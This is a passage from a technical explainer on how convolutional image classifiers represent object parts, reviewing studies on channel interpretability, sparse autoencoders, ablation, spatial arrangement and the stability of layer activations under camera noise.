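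The channels matched human concepts much better than random directions did. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) mentions the common explanation that rectification acts on each channel separately. If a feature has a channel to itself, the bias and rectification can remove weak responses to other things without affecting any other feature. If several features share a channel, the same cut-off applies to all of them.

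#### Why the two tests disagree

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the strongest responses, while the rotation test measures overlap over a whole dataset. A random direction can therefore do well on their test and badly on the rotation test. In a random direction over 256 channels, a typical weight is about 1/16, and the largest is about three times that. If the largest weight belongs to a face channel that gives 100 for a few striking faces and 20 for ordinary ones, that channel adds about 19 to the sum for a striking face and 4 for an ordinary one. If 70 other channels are active with a value of 5 and have weights of 1/16 with random signs, together they typically shift the sum by about 2.6 up or down. The top images could then all be faces, although most faces would hardly stand out from the rest of the dataset.

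For heads, Zhou and colleagues found one rotated combination of channels whose top images looked highly consistent, but it overlapped less with labelled heads across the dataset than the best single channel did.

Like the PASCAL-Part test, the rotation test misses detectors for things without a label. It also compares channels only with random directions, so a deliberate search might still find better directions than the channels.

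#### How training affects the result

How well channels match concepts also depends on details of training. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of the scene network with batch normalisation, which keeps the scale of activations steady. It was slightly more accurate (50.5% instead of 50.0%) but had clearly fewer detectors. They suspected that normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the channels. AlexNet's fairly local code may therefore not be typical of later networks, many of which use batch normalisation. ResNet-152 also uses it and still had a larger number of distinct detectors than AlexNet, though its last convolutional layer has many more channels.

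If channels combine features because a layer has too few channels, a wider layer should separate the features. Zhou and colleagues widened conv5 from 256 to 768 channels in a scene network without the usual fully connected layers. Many more concepts got a detector, while accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, made no significant difference. A shortage of channels may explain some of the mixing, but probably not all of it, unless the widest layers also separated features that the labels don't cover.

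#### Whether other networks learn the same channels

If something about training favors giving a feature its own channel, networks that start from different random weights should end up with many of the same channels. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNets whose accuracies differed by less than 0.2 points. They correlated the activations of each channel in one network with those of every channel in another over ImageNet's validation images. In conv1, 83% of the channels had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share was only 8% in conv4 and 25% in conv5.

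The second network may have the same feature even when none of its channels matches the first network's channel. Two face channels could have a low correlation because they respond most strongly to different faces, or because one peaks over the eyes and the other over the mouth. The networks may also divide a part differently. Li and colleagues imagine one network that covers the range of human faces with six channels and another that does so with five.

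To look for such divisions, Li and colleagues predicted each channel in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. An average of 4.7 channels was enough for a good prediction in conv1, and 2.5 in conv2. From conv3 onward, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. They concluded that networks use a mixture of local and slightly distributed codes, but the evidence comes from the first two layers and doesn't extend to conv5.

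The same method could help explain mixed channels. Li and colleagues wondered whether channels that respond to both wheels and faces are useful or accidents of one training run. If a second network developed a channel with the same combination, the combination would be less likely to be an accident.

### How many channels a class or a part needs

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, asked how many conv5 channels it takes to recognise an object. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and crops of the 20 object classes in PASCAL VOC. For each crop, they kept only each channel's highest activation, which gave 256 numbers.

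For each class, they first trained a linear classifier on all 256 numbers and ranked the channels by the size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on only the top channel, the top two, the top three and so on, in larger steps further down the list. The table shows how many channels it took to reach 50% and 90% of the AP that all 256 channels achieved:

| Class | 50% of full AP | 90% of full AP |
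|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues also measured the AP of single channels. They found good detectors for only a few classes, including bicycle, person, car and cat, and concluded that the code is mostly distributed across channels.

The counts are rough. Fewer channels might be enough if chosen differently, because the ranking comes from one classifier and may put several channels with the same information near the top. People are also PASCAL's most common class, so even a channel with no information about either class would have a higher AP for people than for cows.

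A network can use a distributed code for classes and a local code for parts. If a cow's head, muzzle, torso and legs each had their own channel, recognising cows from every angle would still take many channels.

*Net2Vec* (2018) learned weights for the best conv5 channels so that their combination marked the pixels belonging to a concept. On average, the results were best with 8 channels for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For parts, adding more channels made the results worse, which *Net2Vec* attributes to less stable learning. So 8 is how many channels this method could use well, and a few others may also carry information about a part.

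In the PASCAL-Part experiment, combining channels improved detection on average, which also fits the idea that a small group of channels represents each part. But it did not improve detection of people's heads. This exception and the low counts for the class "person" suggest that the network uses fewer channels to represent human heads than to represent most other parts.

### Finding directions by clustering

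Klindt and colleagues searched for directions that are easier to interpret than channels. They averaged each channel over all positions of an image, so that each image became a point in a space with one dimension per channel. They then used K-means to divide the points into K groups with similar activation patterns, and took the centre of each group as a direction.

In the invented distributed code, the face images would form a group around (2, 2, 0). Scaled to length 1, this direction gives 2.8 for faces and 1.4 for flowers and wheels. It separates faces better than any single channel, but less cleanly than the earlier sum, which subtracted the third channel. A group's centre can't subtract a channel if all activations are zero or positive, because none of its weights can be negative.

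Klindt and colleagues scored a direction by the average similarity of the five images with the highest values along it. They measured similarity with LPIPS, an existing method that compares the images' features in another trained network. They checked this measure against people's guesses about which images would activate a channel. Agreement reached 0.71 for the early layers of a ResNet50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was worse for later layers, so they limited the main analysis to an early layer.

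In that layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes, the K-means directions scored higher than the channels. Their mean score was −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, in arbitrary units where values closer to zero are better. K-means also improved on channels that were already easy to interpret.

These scores use only the five most strongly activating images, the same kind of evidence that made random directions look meaningful. Klindt and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test, in which a program had to predict which of two images would activate a direction more. The K-means directions stayed more predictable than channels even with less extreme images, but their advantage was largest when the program compared colours and smallest when it compared class labels. The experiment also used an early layer,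 which contains few part detectors, so it is weak evidence about parts in conv5.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoders introduced earlier learn their directions by trying to rebuild a layer's activations from the features they extract. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives a standard form. For an activation vector h, the network computes

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d)), ĥ = W_d z − b_h,

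where z holds the features, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the matrices W and vectors b contain learned weights. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once.

The second term can separate features that share channels. In the example with text, the patterns for a face, a flower and a wheel add up to (4, 4, 4), so half of each would reproduce the text pattern (2, 2, 2). If every feature has the value 1 when the thing it represents is present, this solution adds 1.5 to the second sum. A separate text feature would add only 1, so training favours it. Unlike K-means, the autoencoder can also use negative weights in W_e to cancel responses to other things.

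Results for convolutional networks are still limited. The autoencoder study of InceptionV1 mentioned earlier found missing curve detectors, but curves are much simpler than faces. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on a ResNet-18 that had learned from 100 ImageNet classes by self-supervision. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, and only 16 of them (0.1%) could be active for any one input. The paper measured a feature's quality by taking the images that activated it most and finding the share that belonged to their most common class. This share rose when training gave more weight to features that already had a single meaning.

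That measure has the same problem as the earlier tests of channels against single classes. A perfect face feature could score badly because its top images come from many classes. A feature for one dog breed would score well even if it responded mostly to the background in that breed's photographs.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied autoencoders to models that process both images and text. The autoencoders had 1, 4 and 16 times as many features as the original layer had units, and the larger ones found more features with a single meaning. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* notes that autoencoders have found features for object parts and textures in vision transformers. It also warns that a feature's top images can be misleading when the feature is not tied to one place in the image. Because patches exchange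 information, a feature that is active on a face patch may partly depend on something elsewhere in the image.

These measures do not show whether extracted features detect parts more accurately than channels do. A direct comparison would test both on PASCAL-Part, with the same photographs and the same help in placing boxes. It would also need one set of images for choosing the best feature and another for scoring it, because the best of 16,384 features will look better than the best of 256 channels partly by chance.

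## How the later layers use part responses

A channel can respond strongly to a part that has little effect on the network's choice of class. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion tests, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to people's faces, but the class score depended mainly on a dog. In another test, with a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face, and covering the face greatly lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the most probable class was "tennis ball".

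A high activation changes a class score much only if the later layers give it enough weight. Suppose a face channel has an activation of 100 and adds 0.01 to the dog score per unit, while a dog channel has an activation of 40 and adds 0.2 per unit. The face channel then contributes 1 to the dog score and the dog channel contributes 8.

The softmax can also cancel a channel's effect. If a face raises every class score z by the same amount k, every exp(z) is multiplied by exp(k), and the probabilities stay the same. A face therefore changes the probabilities only if it raises some scores more than others. It may help the network choose between "bow tie" and "desk" but not between two breeds of dog.

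### Hiding the same part in several images

Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether hiding a part has the same effect in different images. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the left eye in each. For each image i, they compared a layer's feature vector before covering, x_i, with the vector afterwards, x̃_i:

ε_i = x_i − x̃_i.

They kept only the sign of each entry, which records whether the feature fell, rose or stayed the same. For each pair of dogs, they then measured how many signs differed (the Hamming distance). A low value means that covering the eye changed the features of both dogs in much the same way. They did the same for right eyes, noses and random regions of the dogs:

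| Covered region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random region | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, hiding an eye had a clearly more consistent effect than hiding a random region. The result for noses is less certain because the spread is larger. In layer 7 (fc7), the differences are much smaller than the spread. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between dog breeds.

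However, the values for eyes hardly changed between the two layers, and the gap closed mainly because the value for random regions fell from 0.107 to 0.073. Covering almost any region of a dog may therefore have a similar effect on layer 7, perhaps by weakening the same dog-related units. Comparing values between layers is also risky, because a unit that is zero both before and after covering counts as agreement, and one layer may have more of these units than the other.

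Five images make only ten pairs, and each image appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent. All five dogs also face the camera, so their left eyes are probably in similar places. Layer-5 features keep their positions, so covering the same place in two images will change values at the same positions, whatever is covered. Covering a random region at the same place in all five images would have controlled for this. The experiment suggests that layer 5 can treat corresponding parts of frontal dog faces alike, but not that it does so for other poses or across species.

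### Which channels a class depends on

Covering a part hides it from every channel at once. *Ablation* leaves the image unchanged and sets one channel's output to zero at every position, so it can measure what that channel contributes.

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed each of the 256 conv5 channels in turn from their fine-tuned AlexNet. For a class with n images, they measured the contribution of channel j as

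δ_j = (1/n) Σ (s_i − s_i^j),

where s_i is the class score for image i with all channels and s_i^j is the score without channel j. They called a channel discriminative for the class if δ_j was more than twice the standard deviation of the 256 values.

On average, nine channels passed per class. In total, 105 channels passed for at least one of the 16 classes, so most mattered for only one or two. For bicycles, the most important channels responded to the wheels, and for cats they responded mostly to parts of the head. For horses, they tended to respond to the body and legs.

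In the earlier test with human annotators, about 40% of the discriminative channels marked a part of the object, compared with 7% of all channels. Another 30% marked other things, mostly pieces of a part or several parts together, and 4% marked background. The annotators found no consistent pattern in 18%. So the channels that matter for a class are much more likely than others to mark a part, but most of them don't mark a part that people would name.

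Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then removed groups of channels. The average class score was 69.2 with all channels. Removing the discriminative channels lowered it by 48.6 points, or about 5.4 per channel. Removing all the others lowered it by 28.8 points, or about 0.12 per channel. The two losses add up to 77.4 points, more than the original score, so the effect of removing a channel must depend on which others remain.

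These scores come only from images that contain the object. They show how much the channels support the correct class, but not whether the channels also help the network reject that class in other images.

### Blacking out parts

To measure how much each of the 105 parts from the detection test matters, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues subtracted the average image, then set all the pixels inside the part's PASCAL-Part outline to zero. They then measured how much the object's class score fell.

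Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows for buses. The torso was important for horses and cows but less so for cats and dogs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that pet photographs are often close-ups that leave out much of the body, and that torsos vary more among dogs than among horses. The method probably underestimates the importance of some parts, because the outline of a blacked-out part remains visible.

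Parts that mattered more for the score also tended to have better detectors in conv5. The correlation between the drop in score and the AP of the best combination of channels was 0.65. This seems to support the idea that training produces part detectors because they are useful.

But the size of the part explains most of this relationship. Blacking out a larger part removes more of the object, and the correlation between a part's relative size and the drop in score was 0.87. Larger parts were also easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.7. One can estimate the relationship between usefulness and detection at equal size from these three figures:

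(0.65 − 0.87 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.12.

With 105 parts, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance. The earlier comparison between networks trained for different tasks is better evidence that usefulness matters, because it keeps the parts and their sizes the same.

### Why overall accuracy can hide the effect

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether selective channels matter at all. They measured a channel's class selectivity as

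(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A value of 1 means that only one class activates the channel.

Morcos and colleagues removed channels from an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Removing highly selective channels did no more damage to overall performance than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, it tended to do less damage (a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage), mainly because of the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated. They warned that studying highly selective units could mislead researchers about how a network works.

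The result does not apply directly to a face channel, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as faces. A perfect face detector that gave 1 for every ImageNet photograph with a human face and 0 for the rest would average 0.975 for "bridegroom" and about 0.17 for the other classes, going by the face counts reported earlier. Its class selectivity would be about 0.70, so it would look like a fairly selective bridegroom detector.

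Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a channel that matters for only a few classes, because it averages over all of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore looked at each class separately in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Removing a conv5 channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom". With equally many test images per class, a loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

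For more than half of the conv5 channels in this network, removing the channel made at least one class drop by over 10 points. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls caused the largest drop, 50 points for "waterfall".

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Removing a channel that responded to signs on a white background lowered accuracy most for "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". Removing a wheel channel lowered accuracy for classes in which wheels are an important part. These two channels are the closest examples to the face channel, because the network was trained on the same labels and no single class accounts for what either channel detects.

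Choosing the largest loss among hundreds of classes exaggerates the effect somewhat. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so one extra error lowers a class's accuracy by two points, and some classes will lose several points by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the activation space at random, removed single directions from it, and again took the largest loss in any class. These losses were smaller than those for the original channels, so choosing the worst class can't fully explain the effect of removing a channel.

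Removing a channel can also raise accuracy on some classes, which further hides the channel's effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a unit in a small fully connected network whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on one class by 5.7 points.

#### Removing all but a few channels

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested larger groups of channels in a VGG16 trained on the same 365 scene classes. They measured how well the network could distinguish one class from all the others, where chance is 50%. To avoid picking channels that seemed important only by luck, they ranked the channels on training images and tested the effect on different images.

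The four channels that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows what happened when Bau and colleagues removed groups of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer:

| Channels removed | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
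| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could thus recognise ski resorts almost as well with 20 channels as with all 512, and hardly at all without those 20. The pattern was similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Overall accuracy is almost useless for measuring the damage to the network's recognition of ski resorts, because even a complete failure on one of 365 classes would lower it by at most 0.27 points. It fell by 0.7 points, so most of the drop came from other classes that also used some of the 20 channels.

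In the PASCAL experiment, removing the less important channels did more damage, but the two measures differ. A class score can fall far and still be the highest. VGG16 also has twice as many channels in its last convolutional layer, and scene classification is a different task.

Bau and colleagues also found that the channels that mattered for many classes matched human concepts best. This fits the earlier explanation of the face channel, in which many classes strengthen the response to a part they share.

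#### What a small loss means

A network may use a part even if ablating a channel that detects it causes only a small loss. If two channels detect faces, removing either one may do little because the other remains. Training can encourage this redundancy. When Zhou and colleagues trained a scene network while randomly switching off half of its conv5 channels in each batch of images, removing a single channel did much less damage to the class it affected most. Adding batch normalisation also reduced the damage.

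The result can also depend on the value that replaces the activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. Zero is a normal value for a channel that detects a rare part, because it means the part is absent. Setting the channel to its average gives the later layers a weak signal for the part in every image.

Yosinski and colleagues did not remove conv5_151. If it works like the sign and wheel channels, removing it should mainly affect classes whose photographs often show faces, such as "volleyball" and "bridegroom", and should hardly change overall accuracy. The class in the occlusion example might not be affected at all, even though the face channel was the most active there.

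### Presence or arrangement of parts

AlexNet's later layers can either add up the parts that are present or also take their arrangement into account. Each fc6 unit has a separate weight for every channel at each of the 36 positions in the pooled conv5 map, so it can respond differently to a face above a bow tie than to a face below one.

However, the fully connected layers may not do much complicated work. Zeiler and Fergus trained their version of AlexNet without fc6 and fc7, so that the class scores were weighted sums of the layer-5 values. The top-5 error rose only from 18.1% to 22.4%. This network still had separate weights for each position, so it too could use a part's location.

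#### Networks that ignore arrangement

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a network that can't use large-scale arrangement. BagNet computes class scores separately for many small, overlapping patches of an image and averages them, so the result doesn't depend on where the patches are in the image.

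A BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% using 17-by-17-pixel patches from a 224-by-224 image, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-by-33 patches, it reached 87.6%. Some of the patches that gave the most evidence for a class showed something other than the object. For the tench, a large fish that people often hold up for the camera, they showed fingers in front of a greenish background. For "bridegroom", they showed the place where a suit meets the neck.

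BagNets prove that a network can match AlexNet on ImageNet without using the arrangement of distant parts. They don't prove that AlexNet ignores it, so Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks. For VGG16, they scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method, which creates a new image whose channels have similar values of

G_cd = Σ_p a_c(p) a_d(p).

This sum is large if channels c and d are often active at the same positions, but it doesn't depend on where those positions are. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled images, while people found many of them very hard to recognise. The method may favour the network, since images optimised to match a network's features can contain class evidence that people can't see.

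In a second test, Brendel and Bethge masked several separate patches of an image. If a network only adds up the evidence from each patch, masking them all together should lower the class score by the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. This was approximately true for VGG16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper, more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant patches.

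The second test rules out only some uses of arrangement. A network could add up its evidence and still give a face more weight near the top of the image than near the bottom. The test would then show no interaction, even though the network was using the face's position.

#### Cutting images into tiles

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut photographs into square tiles, shuffled them, and tested how well networks and 20 people could still sort the images into 16 broad categories. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its original accuracy with a three by three grid of tiles, but only 28% with a six by six grid. With the finer grid, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

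The larger tiles are about 75 pixels wide and can contain a whole part, such as a small face. Since shuffling them did little damage, the basic ResNet-50 seems to depend only slightly on the arrangement of large parts.

The collapse with the finer grid doesn't necessarily show that arrangement matters, because the tiles are only about 37 pixels wide and the cuts run through most parts. Only about 2% of all possible 33-by-33-pixel windows would fit inside one of these tiles, compared with about 44% for the larger tiles, so even a network that works like BagNet-33 would lose most of its evidence. Burgert and colleagues similarly conclude that the basic network depends on local shape. The better results with modern training show that this dependence is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

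These results concern the arrangement of different parts, such as a face and a bow tie. The arrangement of the eyes and mouth within a face is a separate matter, because a conv5 channel can detect it before the later layers receive any input. The channel's window is 163 by 163 pixels, much larger than any of these tiles.

#### The same tiles, two objects

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of damaged objects. They used an image generator to create sets of 16 tiles that show one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, in a second. A network scores a point only if it names both objects correctly. A network that used only the contents of the tiles would give the same answer to both images and never score. With nine categories, random guessing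 would succeed for about 1% of the pairs.

| Network | Training | Pairs with both objects correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets with patches of 9 to 33 pixels | ImageNet labels | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | images with text | 77.8% |

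ResNet-50 did better than the BagNets, so it must make some use of arrangement, but it failed on most pairs. The two ViT-B/16 networks had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% for the one trained on labels and 75.0% for SigLIP) but very different scores on the pairs. High accuracy on ImageNet therefore doesn't require good use of arrangement. The low scores may be partly due to the style of the images, since the generator made paintings on grey backgrounds and ImageNet is mostly photographs.

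Doshi and colleagues also compared activations in each layer. In ResNet-50, activations for two images made of the same tiles remained more similar than those for two images of the same kind of object through the last layer. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained on images with text, activations were more similar for two images of the same kind of object.

Another experiment tested where DINOv2 combines distant parts. In one layer at a time, it limited each patch to information from its close neighbours. This greatly reduced the score in the middle layers, while blocking the close neighbours but not the distant patches had little effect. The middle layers of DINOv2 therefore already relate distant parts to each other.

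## Why the last three layers fluctuate while the face channel stays steady

Yosinski and colleagues saw that camera noise alone changed the class probabilities when nothing from the 1,000 classes was in front of the webcam. The values in fc6 and fc7 were similarly sensitive, while conv5 detectors such as the face channel kept responding to the parts they detect.

The network's confident predictions for photographs are not a fair comparison, because the software read the photographs from files. A file contains the same pixels every time, so the output can't fluctuate, whatever the photograph shows. To separate the effect of the noise from that of the missing object, one would have to point the camera at an object from one of the classes.

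### Measuring the change

Layers differ in size and in how strongly they respond, so comparing them requires a common scale. If h(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, and ε is a disturbance such as camera noise, the relative change is

‖h(x + ε) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. If a layer's activations have a length of 100 and noise moves them by 2, the relative change is 2%. The same formula works for the map of a single channel. *Instant Video Models* (2025) defines a related measure for video, the average difference between the outputs for neighbouring frames. It applies this measure to intermediate features as well as final outputs, and names sensor noise as one cause of fluctuation.

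The choice of measure can reverse the result. If two activations change from (10, 0) to (12, 0), the relative change is 20%, but a cosine measure shows no change because it compares only directions. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) found such a conflict in real networks when studying adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to make a classifier fail. The disturbance stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped in the fully connected layer when measured by normalised error. When measured by cosine, it grew in the convolutional layers and, in all but one network, shrank in the fully connected layer.

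### Close scores at the output

The softmax can turn small changes in the class scores into large changes in probability. Suppose two classes share nearly all of the probability, and noise lowers the higher score by 0.3 and raises the other by 0.3. If the first class led by 0.1, it now trails by 0.5, and its probability falls from 52% to 38%. If it led by 7, it still leads by 6.4, and its probability falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

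A small change in one score changes that class's probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is close to zero when the network is nearly certain, so fluctuations in the scores barely change a confident prediction. When no class has a high probability, the same fluctuations are visible in the probabilities. For example, a class at 5% rises to 6.6% if its score goes up by 0.3 and the others stay the same.

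The softmax probably accounts for part of the fluctuation in the probabilities. It can't account for the fluctuation in fc6 and fc7, because the network computes both layers before the softmax.

### The number of inputs

Each fc6 unit computes a weighted sum of 9,216 pooled conv5 values from the whole frame, while each conv5 value is a weighted sum of 1,728 values and depends on only part of the image. The larger sum can have more noise in absolute terms. If every input has independent noise of size σ and every weight has size w, the noise in a sum of n inputs is about σw√n.

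However, the signal may grow faster than the noise. If all n inputs have the value h and all the weights add to the sum, the signal is nwh and the noise is σ/(h√n) of the signal. For fc6, √n is 96, compared with about 42 for conv5, so fc6's sum would be steadier.

The result changes if only a few inputs carry a signal. With 20 active inputs among noisy ones, the ratio of noise to signal is 96σ/(20h) in the larger sum and 42σ/(20h) in the smaller one, so the ratio is more than twice as high in the larger sum. This could happen when a scene contains little evidence for any class, although rectification in conv5 would remove much of the noise from inactive inputs.

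The size of the window matters more for movement than for camera noise. Camera noise is everywhere in the image, so it also reaches a conv5 value, which depends on about half of the pixels. But a hand waving in one corner can affect every fc6 unit without changing the conv5 values for a face on the other side of the frame.

#### Limits on how much a layer can amplify

Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each AlexNet layer can enlarge a change in its input. The limit L for a layer φ satisfies

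‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

for every input x and every change r. They obtained it from the layer's weights, as the largest factor by which the weights can stretch any input:

| Layer | Upper limit on amplification |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 2.75 |
| conv2 | 10 |
| conv3 | 7 |
| conv4 | 7.5 |
| conv5 | 11 |
| fc6 | 3.12 |
| fc7 | 4 |
| fc8 | 4 |

The fully connected layers have lower limits than every convolutional layer except conv1. This counts against the idea that they are unstable simply because they have so many weights. But the limits apply to absolute change, so if fc6's activations are much smaller than its inputs, the relative change can still grow by more than a factor of 3.12. The limits also describe the worst possible disturbance, which camera noise is unlikely to resemble.

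### Random noise and adversarial changes

A 227-by-227 colour image has 154,587 values. A random change to all of them typically has only about 1/393 of its length along any one direction. An adversarial change can point entirely in the direction that affects the network most.

Szegedy and colleagues showed the difference with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of images.

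Random and adversarial changes also develop differently from layer to layer. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) scaled both to the same size and followed them through a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input. In the last of the network's three stages, the random changes shrank while the adversarial ones grew sharply. Near the end, the adversarial changes, unlike the random ones, lined up closely with the direction that the final block amplifies most.

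*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) comes closest to measuring relative change under random noise. It trained VGG-19, a network similar to VGG16, on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, then added noise to the input of one layer at a time. The noise was 10% as long as the layer's original input, and its effect decreased rapidly in higher layers. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) similarly suggests that random noise may affect the early feature detectors most, whereas the effect of an adversarial attack increases layer by layer.

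These results make it unlikely that later layers amplify random noise in general. But the results come from images like those the networks had learned to classify, and the webcam scene was unlike those images.

Studies that test only adversarial changes are weaker evidence about webcam noise. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that such changes grow gradually through a network and produce activity in regions with no relevant content. It also found this feature noise hard to compare between networks of different designs. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), Yun, Masukawa and colleagues compared adversarial changes with harmless transformations across 12 combinations of dataset and network. They measured how much the change grew from each layer to the next and used harmless transformations to set a limit for each step. At least one step exceeded its limit in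 87.5% of adversarial pairs and 3.6% of harmless ones. The second figure is low partly because harmless transformations set the limits, but the difference still shows why an adversarial result can't replace a measurement of camera noise.

### What rectification hides

Rectification sets negative sums to zero, so noise doesn't affect a channel's output while the sum stays negative. If a conv5 channel has a sum of −3 at some position and noise moves it between −4 and −2, the output remains zero. The same noise around a sum of 3 would move the output between 2 and 4. A face channel's map can therefore stay completely dark away from the face, even though the sums there fluctuate.

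But fc6 and fc7 are also rectified, and only the class scores in fc8 are not. Rectification can explain why fc6 and fc7 fluctuate more than conv5 only if more of their units lie close to zero, where noise can switch them on and off. This is plausible for a scene that only weakly resembles any class, but Yosinski and colleagues report no activation values for fc6 or fc7 that could confirm it.

Neither rectification nor max pooling enlarges a change in absolute terms, as Szegedy and colleagues note. But rectification can enlarge the relative change. Suppose noise moves two values from (1, −10) to (2, −10), a relative change of 10%. After rectification, the values move from (1, 0) to (2, 0), a relative change of 100%. The same effect may explain why a sensitivity ratio in the *Neuron Sensitivity* study rose at the rectification steps and fell at the convolutions. So rectification can keep an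 inactive channel steady and still make the layer as a whole look less stable.

### A chosen channel against a whole layer

The researchers picked the face channel because it was easy to interpret, and compared it with whole layers. If each of the 256 conv5 channels had only a 5% chance of looking steady during a session, about 13 would look steady. Someone looking for a good example would find one, and would probably ignore the channels that flickered without an obvious meaning.

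The opposite bias affects fc6. If 2% of its 4,096 units flicker, the viewer sees about 82 units flicker, and the layer looks unstable even if the rest barely change. A steady face unit is also hard to find there, because fc6 has no maps that show a response following a face across the image.

A single feature is not necessarily steadier than its layer. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how strongly a feature's values in one video frame correlate with those in the next. The correlation was 0.435 for the raw features of the vision transformer DINOv2, but only 0.277 for the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from them. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest few features for each image patch, so a small change can replace one feature with another. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, disappear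 in frame 4 and return in frame 6. conv5_151 may therefore look unusually steady because of how the researchers chose it. An equivalent comparison in fc6 would require finding the unit that best tracks faces and measuring how much it fluctuates.

Stability was also judged differently in the two layers. A conv5 detector counted as steady as long as it kept responding, even if its exact values changed, while any visible change in fc6 counted as fluctuation.

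### Classes that are absent from the scene

Training adjusts the later layers to separate the 1,000 classes on training images. Keeping the lion score high across different photographs of lions lowers the loss. Training never computes the loss on a webcam view of someone's room, so it doesn't directly discourage the class scores from fluctuating there.

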